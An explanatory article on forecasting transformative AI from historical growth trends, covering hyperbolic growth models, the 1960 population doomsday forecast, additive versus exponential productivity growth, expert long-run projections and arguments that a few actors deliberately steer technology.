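# Forecasting transformative AI from historical growth trends, compared with theories of deliberate direction

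## What does it mean to forecast AI from growth history?

Forecasting transformative AI from growth history means extending long-run trends in economic and technological growth into the future to judge whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world as much as farming or industry did. Much of the recent work comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains that the organisation wanted a working estimate of when such AI might arrive to help decide which causes to fund.

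The method has two kinds of critics. Economists who forecast as far as 2100 usually expect the steady growth of the last 150 years to continue. Other critics doubt that technology follows a curve at all. They think a few states, firms and laboratories decide its direction, and that a trend continues only while the decisions supporting it remain in place.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises each year. Its doubling time is the number of years it takes to double at that rate, roughly 70 divided by the percentage. This estimate is slightly low at high rates. For 30% growth, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, GWP last doubled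 between 2000 and 2019, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after a century, starting from 1 | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 1.1 | World output at some point between 5000 BCE and 1400 CE |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 | Output per person in the most advanced economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 | World output in recent times |
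| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion | Nowhere yet, for the world as a whole |

Growth of 30% a year would multiply output nearly fourteenfold in a decade. It is hard to believe that such growth could last a century, but it would not need to last that long to make the world unrecognisable.

The rate can itself stay put or change, and much of the dispute is about which. Take three quantities that start at 10 and reach 12 after one step:

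- Growth by a constant amount: 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22.
- Exponential growth: 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9, 29.9.
- Hyperbolic growth: 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, and then no value at all.

The top series gains 2 at every step, so its percentage growth falls. The exponential series gains 20% at every step, so its doubling time stays constant. Economists who speak of "constant growth" nearly always mean this constant percentage. In the hyperbolic series, the percentage rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Its formula is 60 divided by (6 − *t*), where *t* is the number of steps, so at *t* = 6 it divides by zero. Going from 10 to 20 takes three steps, from 20 to 40 one and a half, and from 40 to 80 three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into six steps.

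One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. In Roodman's notation, the growth rate equals *s* times *y* to the power *B*, where *y* is the size of the thing growing. If *B* is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises with size, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. A real economy could follow such a curve for a while but would have to leave it at some point. The three series are also close together early on (14, 14.4 and 15 at the third value), so a short stretch of noisy historical data will often fit more than one of them.

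### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced "transformative AI" as Open Philanthropy's own term. The short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this defines the technology by its effect, a system could qualify without being conscious or having many of the abilities that humans have.

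Karnofsky knew that this definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one that a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It might be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. Or AI-based surveillance, weapons or similar technologies might become advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition.

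Readers tended to underestimate the scale of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than that from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller. Still, the comparison with AI is loose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change on a par with the industrial revolution.

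Defining transformative AI by a growth rate makes it measurable. In a draft report that Davidson quotes, Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent pace. Davidson's own threshold is for "explosive growth", meaning GWP growth above 30% a year. Unlike Cotra's definition, it doesn't require AI to be the cause. An AI-driven boom of 25% a year would meet her definition but not his threshold.

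A drawback of the growth version is that national accounts would show the change only once it was under way, and might hardly show it at all if AI transformed the world mainly through surveillance or weapons.

### Three inferences that people run together

Arguments about growth and AI tend to mix the following claims, which start from different data and can fail separately:

1. World output has accelerated over thousands of years, so it will probably accelerate again, and AI would be the cause.
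2. Some technical measure, such as the price of computing power, has improved at a regular pace, so AI will reach a certain ability by a certain date.
3. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century, so forecasts of an economic explosion and of rapid AI progress both deserve doubt.

Forecasting AI from growth history starts with the observation that economic growth has sped up over time. In the series Davidson uses, annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continues, growth would reach 30% within decades. Linking this projection to AI requires a separate judgement about what could cause such a jump. Roodman, who fitted a statistical model to the long record, names AI as the most plausible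 cause if output does greatly increase. Someone could accept the projection but expect a different cause, or expect AI to speed up growth while thinking the ancient data worthless. Davidson also uses economic models in which machines replace workers and researchers.

A forecast can use a technical measure instead of GWP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when the computation needed to train a transformative system would become affordable, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and the willingness to spend. Forecasts of this type are weakest where they infer an ability from the measure. Karnofsky's 2016 post for Open Philanthropy considered older attempts to date the moment when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. He thought the moment might already have passed, and that it had very limited relevance to what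 AI could do. So hardware could reach the predicted level on time without transformative AI following. Even after AI gains an ability, its use has to spread through the economy before it affects GWP.

The historian Henry Adams did not keep these steps separate. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* how, in 1904, he turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, and later extended the law to thought. He expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Coal figures are evidence about coal and perhaps about industry, but they are very poor evidence about thought.

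A sceptical argument extrapolates from steady growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and Davidson calls the extension of that trend the "standard story". The experts in the fullest survey he could find agreed with it, with a mean forecast of 2.1% annual growth per person to 2100. Their forecast is limited evidence, because the surveyors showed them growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but told them nothing about the longer record or about AI.

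The record of steady growth is direct evidence against a forecast of explosive growth, because both concern nearly the same quantity. It counts against a forecast of AI abilities only if the forecast defines AI by its effect on growth. Davidson says explicitly that strong reasons to expect GWP growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century, in Cotra's sense of the term. They would not rule out a machine that could do a scientist's job but for some reason had little effect on output. Sceptics who rely on growth data and enthusiasts who rely on technical trends can therefore argue for a long time without noticing that they are discussing different claims.

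Fisher and Severini go further and argue that the whole dispute is more about history than technology. They sort expectations by whether obstacles to innovation multiply faster than innovations (stagnation), at the same pace (a steady state) or more slowly (a singularity, or runaway progress). They claim that no scientific proof can settle which case we are in. That seems too strong. Proof is out of reach, but we can measure how much research effort each advance takes and how much of a job a machine can do, and those measurements should influence forecasts.

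### Outside and inside views

Forecasters often describe the choice between long and short records using two terms from psychology, the "inside view" and the "outside view". In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished evidence about a particular case from knowledge of how similar cases turned out. People rely on the first and neglect the second, even when they have little evidence about the case. Kahneman and Tversky called this habit an "internal approach" and recommended using an "external" one alongside it. These approaches later became known as the inside and outside views.

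Kahneman describes where the idea came from in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year of work, he asked the members how long the rest would take, and their guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable projects. About 40% had never finished, and the expert could think of none that had taken less than seven years. The others had not known this, and the expert had not connected it with his own guess. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, but he defends the general habit of starting from the record of similar projects and adjusting for the particular case.

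Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 procedure moves an intuitive forecast toward the average for similar cases, and moves it further when the field is less predictable. Suppose a publisher intuitively expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of its type average 4,000, and he can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. The procedure converts the 80% into an accuracy score of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1) and keeps that fraction of the 8,000-copy gap between his estimate and the average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

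Kahneman and Tversky's forecasting procedure is awkward to apply to AI. They note that long-term forecasts never have directly relevant data on outcomes, since the outcomes lie in the distant future. They also concede that their procedure is very unlikely to predict an exceptional result beyond anything yet observed. World growth of 30% a year would be such a result. To predict it, a forecaster has to extend a curve rather than average past growth rates.

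Roodman nonetheless calls his model of growth since 10,000 BCE an outside view. He treats the expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as the inside view, because it relies on specifics such as slowing population growth. One could easily swap the labels, since growth rates in rich countries since 1870 are also a class of past cases, and arguably a better matched one. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticized such loose use of the term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). His rough impression was that only a fifth of uses still involved a class of similar cases. The rest covered trend extrapolation (GWP trends are his example), deference to experts, and even distaste for weird conclusions. He worried that people would trust these other methods because of the original method's good reputation. The worry is justified here, because the evidence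 that reference classes improve forecasts of textbooks and building projects does not transfer to growth extrapolation, though extrapolating growth may still be worth doing.

### Deliberate direction

Forecasting AI from growth history assumes that past growth is some guide to the future. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that particular people's choices hardly alter. Its opponents think these choices matter a great deal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults determinist scenarios of AI for understating how institutions and interests shape technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) more sharply criticizes essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It finds that they present artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks) as the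 next in a long line of historical ages, when it is the contingent result of recent investment decisions.

This criticism applies more to the rhetoric of growth forecasts than to their statistics. Extrapolating a growth curve doesn't require believing that growth is destined. The curve reflects the combined choices of a vast number of farmers, traders and inventors, and extending it assumes that future choices will add up in much the same way. That assumption seems reasonable when many people choose independently, but less so if a few boards and governments make the choices that matter, since one change of mind could then alter the trend. The core of the case for deliberate direction is that a few identifiable actors steer technical change by picking a goal and committing resources to it.

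People who try to steer technology might control three things, which are often not distinguished carefully enough. They might control the *speed* of technical change by spending more or less on work that would have gone ahead anyway. They might control its *direction* by influencing which technologies get money and talent, such as AI that assists scientists or AI for surveillance. Or they might control *occurrence*, which is whether a given technology comes into existence at all.

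Public arguments mix delaying superintelligence with preventing it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction, as treating disaster as virtually certain without immediate action to halt or slow the development of superintelligence. Slowing development changes when superintelligence arrives, while a halt, if it lasts, prevents it from arriving at all. A five-year delay would invalidate a forecast for 2030 but barely affect one for 2100, whereas a permanent ban would invalidate both.

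In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and elsewhere, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a conjecture about whether technologies will be developed at all. As the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it, humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. This leaves both the speed and direction of development open, because "eventually" could mean a decade or a thousand years, and the conjecture does not specify the order in which capabilities will arrive.

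Belief in a forecast also affects whether it comes true. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was and raced to build it before their rivals. In their view, doubt about the forecast leaves governments and companies more room to choose.

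## What has growth looked like since the Industrial Revolution?

World output grew by about half a percent a year in the eighteenth century and by nearly 5% a year in the decades after the Second World War. Since then it has grown by a little over 3% a year. The growth rate of output per person in the most advanced economies has varied much less.

Most of these figures are based on the work of the economist Angus Maddison, who spent decades estimating countries' past output. An international group of scholars, the Maddison Project, now extends and corrects his estimates. The latest release is the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, which covers 169 countries up to 2022.

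Each cell in the table below gives average yearly growth, with the doubling time in brackets. The world columns use Maddison's own totals, which end in 2008. The last column uses the Maddison Project's 2020 update and runs to 2016. It follows Britain up to 1870 and the United States afterwards, because Bolt and van Zanden, two economic historians who maintain the data, find that the two countries drew level in 1880.

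| Period | World output | World population | Output per person at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% (130 years) | 0.5% (150 years) | 0.3% (260 years) |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% (74 years) | 0.4% (170 years) | 1.1% (61 years) |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% (33 years) | 0.8% (87 years) | 1.7% (40 years) |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% (38 years) | 0.9% (75 years) | 1.1% (62 years) |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% (14 years) | 1.9% (36 years) | 2.5% (29 years) |
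| 1973 onwards | 3.4% (21 years) | 1.5% (45 years) | 1.6% (43 years) |

World Bank estimates for 2015 to 2025 imply growth of about 3.1% a year, so the slowdown since 1973 has not reversed.

Growth in world output is roughly the sum of growth in population and growth in output per person. Before 1820, nearly all of it came from population growth. After that, output per person began to rise too, and by 2020 it had increased by 1,271%, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). That is an average of 1.3% a year.

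The earliest figures in the table are much less reliable than the latest. No official statistics cover all the components of output before 1900, according to the project's documentation, which Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* reproduces. For earlier periods, historians often infer output from wages and the size of towns. Bolt and van Zanden grade their estimates from 1 (high quality) to 4 (low quality). Every region scores 1 in 1950, but none scores better than 3 in 1820, the first year for which they can estimate output per person in all the major regions. A world total for 1700 is therefore mostly a population estimate multiplied by a guess at output per person.

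### Britain's slow acceleration

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered estimates of British economic growth in the first few decades after 1760, when historians had thought the economy took off. Cotton and iron had expanded very quickly, but they were a small part of an economy in which most people still worked in old ways.

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later reconstructed English output back to the thirteenth century, and the Maddison Project uses their series. In 2011 dollars, British output per person grew 0.3% a year in the eighteenth century, from about 2,410 in 1700 to 3,340 in 1800. It was almost unchanged in 1820, at 3,310, and reached 3,550 in 1830. A statistician with perfect accounts in 1830 would therefore have found output per person only 6% higher than in 1800. It then grew 1.2% a year, reaching 5,830 by 1870.

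Output per person is a poor guide to technology in this period, because changes in population also affected it. When plague killed much of the workforce, the survivors had more land each and earned more, even though farming methods had not improved. Rapid population growth held wages down for the same reason. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 after allowing for this effect. They find no productivity growth before 1600, then 2% per decade until 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are very low by modern standards. Productivity takes 350 years to double at 2% per decade, and about 140 years at 5%.

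Productivity growth therefore began more than a century and a half before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution, and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with starting it. Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster output growth after 1760 came from the falling importance of land. Farming needs land, whose supply hardly grows, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Factories need far less land, so as production shifted to them, population growth did less to reduce output per worker, and output could grow faster without a matching rise in productivity growth.

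The details are still being revised. In slides from November 2022, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated growth at 3% per decade from 1600 and 4% from 1760, a much smaller increase than in the published version. Both versions date the start of growth to 1600. This gradual build-up illustrates the drawback of defining transformative AI by growth, since the original industrial transformation was well under way before it was clearly visible in output per person.

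### A peak for the world and a flat line at the frontier

Between 1820 and 1973, world growth rose in every period of the table except the one containing the two world wars and the Depression. Growth has slowed over the last fifty years or so, although someone who drew the curve in 1973 could reasonably have expected it to keep steepening. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis from a group that studies the future of AI, growth fell well behind the long accelerating trend during the twentieth century.

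The acceleration and the peak are less clear in the United States, which has been at the frontier for most of this time. Its output per person rose from $2,674 in 1820 to $53,015 in 2016, or about 1.5% a year. Forecasters often quote 1.7% for the period since 1820, based on Maddison's older figures. Most of the difference comes from one correction. Evidence for 1907 to 1909 put American output per person 26% above the British level, a larger lead than in the old series. Bolt and van Zanden adjusted the American series for 1908 to 1950 to fit, which raised the earlier levels and so reduced measured growth. The documentation for the 2023 release describes an adjustment to the British series instead, so the second digit of the American growth rate is uncertain.

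Growth in American output per person has also been steady only when averaged over very long periods. On the 2020 figures, it was 1.3% a year from 1900 to 1950, 2.2% from 1950 to 2000 and 0.9% from 2000 to 2016. The fastest of these rates is still less than three times the slowest, whereas world output grew nine times as fast after 1950 as in the eighteenth century.

World output per person can grow faster than output per person at the technological frontier because poorer countries can copy existing technology. Between 2000 and 2010, world output per person grew by 2.9% a year, while American output per person grew by only 0.7% a year and China's doubled over the decade. The world rate was as fast as it had been between 1950 and 1970. Catch-up growth runs out as countries approach the frontier. Explosive growth would require the frontier itself to advance much faster, which has no precedent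 in the American record.

### Constant percentages or constant additions

Economists usually assume that technology improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, but Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it improves by a constant amount.

His claim concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody can measure it directly. As The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains, economists take the growth of output, subtract the part that comes from more capital and more labour, and treat what remains as TFP. If *A* is its level, the two views of how it changes over *n* years are:

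- Exponential: *A* after *n* years = *A* today × (1 + *g*)ⁿ
- Additive: *A* after *n* years = *A* today + *b* × *n*

Here *g* is a fixed percentage and *b* is a fixed amount. In Roodman's equation, exponential growth has *B* = 0 and additive growth has *B* = −1, so under additive growth the growth rate halves each time the level doubles.

Telling additive growth from exponential growth takes a lot of data. A quantity that starts at 100 reaches 122 after twenty years if it grows by 1% a year, and 120 if it gains 1 a year. Philippon therefore uses long series, which NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* lists as British TFP from 1600 to 1914 and American TFP from 1890. He compares how useful the two models' forecasts are over long horizons, and the additive model beats the exponential one in every country for which he has TFP data, whether rich or still catching up.

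But over the longer record, Philippon finds that the yearly addition changed size in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. If each straight line is steeper than the last, a chain of them can look much like an exponential curve. A contributor to *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, an EA Forum thread, points to a critique that reached this conclusion. The critique argues that exponentials fit longer periods better when the comparison is fair, and that the straight line fits recent data well more because of assumptions about random error than because of the shape of growth.

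Newer work strengthens Philippon's case for the United States. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability for each model and updates it on the data. Even when the additive model started with a low probability, the American data moved the result in its favour. The paper also reports that professional forecasts and TFP series from other countries fit the additive model and not the exponential one. These results are good evidence about next year's productivity given its current level, but much weaker evidence about productivity in 2100, because by Philippon's account the additions have changed size three times in about 350 years, and the model does not predict the next change.

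How much is at stake? Suppose TFP stands at 100 in 2026 and is growing by 1% a year, which for the moment is also an addition of 1. Better technology encourages investment, so output per worker rises by more than TFP does. In the standard textbook case, where capital earns a third of income and grows in line with output, output per worker is proportional to *A* to the power 1.5. Setting it at 100 in 2026 as well gives:

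| Year | Output per worker, exponential TFP | Output per worker, additive TFP | Yearly growth, exponential TFP | Yearly growth, additive TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2050 | 143 | 138 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 2075 | 208 | 182 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 2100 | 302 | 230 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

After 25 years the two paths differ by less than 4%, a gap that one bad recession could hide. By 2100 exponential growth has tripled output per worker, while additive growth has multiplied it by 2.3. Under additive growth the yearly gain still rises, from 1.5 units at the start to about 2 at the end, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The gap in 2100 is large for a pension fund but hardly matters for a forecast of explosive growth, because a decade of growth at 30% a year would have a far larger effect on output.

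### Were the great inventions one-off?

The economist Robert Gordon offers a gloomier account of slowing growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and the telephone arrived close together and took decades to spread. Many of the gains, such as bringing clean piped water into homes, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner and then stopped getting faster. Gordon thinks computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life, and he expects an ageing population and stalled progress in education to slow growth further.

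The figures for output per person support Gordon's case less than one might expect. In the 2020 data, American output per person grew by 1.6% a year from 1870 to 1970 and by 1.7% from 1970 to 2016. Gordon relies instead on output per hour and TFP, which did grow more slowly after 1970. Output per person kept rising in those years because more women took paid work. The weak growth since 2000 fits his account much better.

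One reply to Gordon is that new great inventions can keep arriving, even though each happens only once. In 1870 someone could have made his argument about steam engines and railways, and would have been wrong. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, follow the economist Charles Jones in suggesting that American growth may have been stable for so long because a new general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use, such as electricity or the computer) has arrived every few decades.

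If technology advances by a constant amount each year, as in Philippon's model, a falling percentage growth rate doesn't mean people have become less inventive. The model implies that TFP growth, measured in absolute terms, has been stable in the United States but has slowed in the euro area since the late 1990s.

Gordon is convincing about what the old inventions can no longer provide, but less so about future ones, because a list of past inventions can't show that the next will have smaller effects. The optimistic reply has a similar weakness, because it assumes that general-purpose technologies arrive regularly when there have been too few to establish that another will arrive on schedule.

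### What standard methods project

Economists who need growth figures for 2100 mostly want them for climate policy, since future output affects both emissions and the ability to cope with warming. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of experts with a statistical method. Its main result is a median growth rate of 2.1% a year in world output per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Davidson's "standard story" draws on the same survey.

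Over ninety years, growth of 2.1% a year multiplies output per person by about 6.5. At 1%, one standard deviation lower, the multiple is 2.4, and at 3.2%, one standard deviation higher, it is 17. Christensen and colleagues conclude that climate studies had assumed far too little uncertainty about growth.

The survey's range comes closer to including explosive growth than it first appears. Suppose output per person grew by 2.1% a year for eighty years and by 30% a year for ten. The average over the ninety years would be 4.9%, about two and a half standard deviations above the median. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve, an average at least that high would have a probability of roughly 0.6%. But the survey materials left AI out, so the tail of the distribution mostly reflects disagreement about ordinary growth and is weak evidence about the chance of an AI-driven boom.

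Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) relied on data alone in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*. They took output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and filtered out fluctuations shorter than about fifteen years, such as business cycles. They split each country's path into a growth factor common to the whole world and the country's own deviation from it. The common factor can speed up or slow down for long periods. The deviations fade very slowly, with half-lives from 78 to 502 years. The researchers then simulated the next 50 and 100 years many times to see how widely the paths spread.

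They spread very widely, even though pooling the countries narrowed the range. The filtering step helps explain why, because it leaves only 17 numbers that describe long-run movement for a country with all 118 years of data. A century of annual statistics contains few separate observations of how growth changes from one generation to the next. In the same data, the median country's average growth rate was 2.1% a year, so the experts' central forecast for this century is close to last century's rate.

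Liu and McKibbin reviewed the projections of the past decade and made their own to 2050. Their model builds output up from separate industries and links countries through trade and investment. The studies they reviewed generally project that growth in world output per person will keep slowing because of ageing populations, slower technical progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. The projections vary much more for poor countries than for rich ones. Liu and McKibbin think AI could offset the productivity slowdown in advanced economies and sustain growth, a far smaller effect than a tenfold acceleration.

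They describe their baseline projections as "conservative with respect to major technological breakthroughs", which they think are likely before 2050 but too uncertain in nature to include. A baseline is meant to help governments compare policies, which doesn't require an accurate forecast. Because this one excludes major breakthroughs by assumption, it isn't evidence that AI won't transform the economy.

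Statistical methods exclude breakthroughs less explicitly. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, Müller and Watson (2016) estimated ranges for average American growth over the next 10 to 75 years. Their method allows average growth to drift, but it assumes that year-to-year changes will keep the same statistical character as in the past. The ranges therefore allow for another depression or post-war boom, but they account for a new cause of growth, such as machines that do most research, only if its effects happen to resemble something already in the data. The model of 113 countries also has no mechanism that makes a larger world economy grow faster, which hyperbolic growth requires.

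The projections therefore agree partly because they omit the same things. They are reasonable estimates of growth in a century without a break in trend, but the chance of a break has to be estimated from other evidence. Growth has broken from its trend in both directions over the past three hundred years. A forecaster in 1820 who extended the growth rate of the previous 120 years would have predicted about a quarter of the output that the world produced in 1950. A forecaster in 1973 who extended the post-war rate would have overestimated world output in 2008 by about two-thirds.

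## What happens if ten thousand years of growth are extended forward?

The forecasts described so far extend at most a few centuries of growth forward and imply a world economy several times its present size by 2100. But over the ten thousand years since the first farmers, growth has tended to speed up as the economy got bigger, and a curve fitted to this pattern reaches infinity around the middle of this century.

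### Why the curve reaches infinity

Hyperbolic growth follows Roodman's equation with *B* above zero. Written for the yearly gain in *y* instead of its growth rate, the equation is:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The constant *s* sets the general pace. Dividing both sides by *y* gives back the growth rate:

g = s · y^B

With *B* = 0.55, for example, each doubling of *y* raises the growth rate by about 46%.

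To find when *y* becomes infinite, it is easier to follow a second quantity, *x* = y^(−B), which shrinks as *y* grows. The chain rule gives dx/dt = −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt. Substituting the first equation for dy/dt cancels every *y*, which leaves dx/dt = −sB. So *x* falls by the same amount every year until it hits zero, and at that moment *y* is infinite. The time this takes is the current value of *x* divided by its speed, or y^(−B)/(sB). Since g = s · y^B, that simplifies to:

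time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If *B* is 1 and growth is 2% a year, the curve has 50 years left. If *B* is 0.5, it has 100.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the growth rate at any date, which is 1/(*B* × time left). Each doubling takes a fixed share of the remaining time, which is half when *B* is 1 and about a third when *B* is 0.55. If *B* is very small, projected growth might not reach infinity for thousands of years, so a forecast depends heavily on how precisely the data determine *B*.

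### The doomsday forecast of 1960

The best-known use of this equation was to forecast population rather than output. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster and colleagues began by contrasting humans with other animals, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose growth slows as crowding leaves them short of food and space. The researchers suggested that because humans can talk to one another and form coalitions, a larger human population might cope better with nature, and grow faster, than a smaller one.

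They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after dropping figures that seemed to be copies of one another. Their best-fitting curve put population at 179 billion divided by the number of years left, with that number raised to the power 0.99. In the notation above, *B* is about 1.01. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7%, which is small for two thousand years of rough data.

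The fitted date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to 13 November, but with an error that wide the exact day was a joke. Roodman and others have read it that way, though Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* took the equations seriously when they appeared. The article's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. Technology had always kept up with the need for food, so von Foerster and colleagues expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To avoid this, the researchers wanted the birth rate cut to about half its level, which meant families with slightly more than two children.

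The table compares their formula's values for the middle of each year with the population series Roodman uses. The last figure in the right-hand column is a current estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 25 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

On 13 November 2026 the formula has no value at all, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

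For three decades the forecast looked too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population fell behind the curve around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but the gap was so small that whether population was ahead depends on whose figures one uses.

The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% in 1968, and has since halved. Population was well above the curve at the time, so it stayed above for another 25 years even as growth slowed. Throughout those years, anyone judging the forecast by population size would have thought it was doing well, although its central assumption, that growth rises with population, was no longer true. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for.

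"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defends its date for infinite population by claiming that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors shrink mainly because the date gets closer, and each is somewhere between a seventh and a quarter of the time remaining. The paper's margin of 5.5 years measures how far the data scatter around the curve, and it can't include the chance that people will start having fewer children.

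A curve fitted to output also becomes infinite at a date that has already passed. If *B* is 1, then 1 divided by output falls in a straight line over time, which makes the pattern easy to check. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, finds such a line in Maddison's figures for world output from the year 1000 to 1955. The line reaches zero, which implies infinite output, in 1972. Output departed from the line in about 1955 and has since grown roughly exponentially. Nielsen fitted the line long afterwards and never forecast an explosion in 1972, but someone with the same data and method in 1955 would have done so, after more than nine centuries of good fit.

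### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how a large population speeds up its own growth. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two old ideas. One is that a new technique, unlike a plough, can serve everyone at once. The other comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought population would grow until people were back at subsistence. In its simplest form the argument has three steps:

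1. Land is fixed, so output per person falls as population rises and increases as technology improves.
2. Population adjusts until output per person is at subsistence. Better technology therefore produces more people, not richer ones. If land earns a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and everybody can use them all, so technology improves twice as fast.

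Together, these steps make the population growth rate proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with *B* = 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

A good fit to one curve can't show that ideas caused the growth, since there is only one world history. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If the model is right, regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster.

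In 1500, the regions with more land also had more advanced technology. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* recounts that the Old World was the most advanced when Columbus restored contact with the Americas. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, quotes Kremer on Flinders Island, which has only about 680 square kilometres of land. Its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

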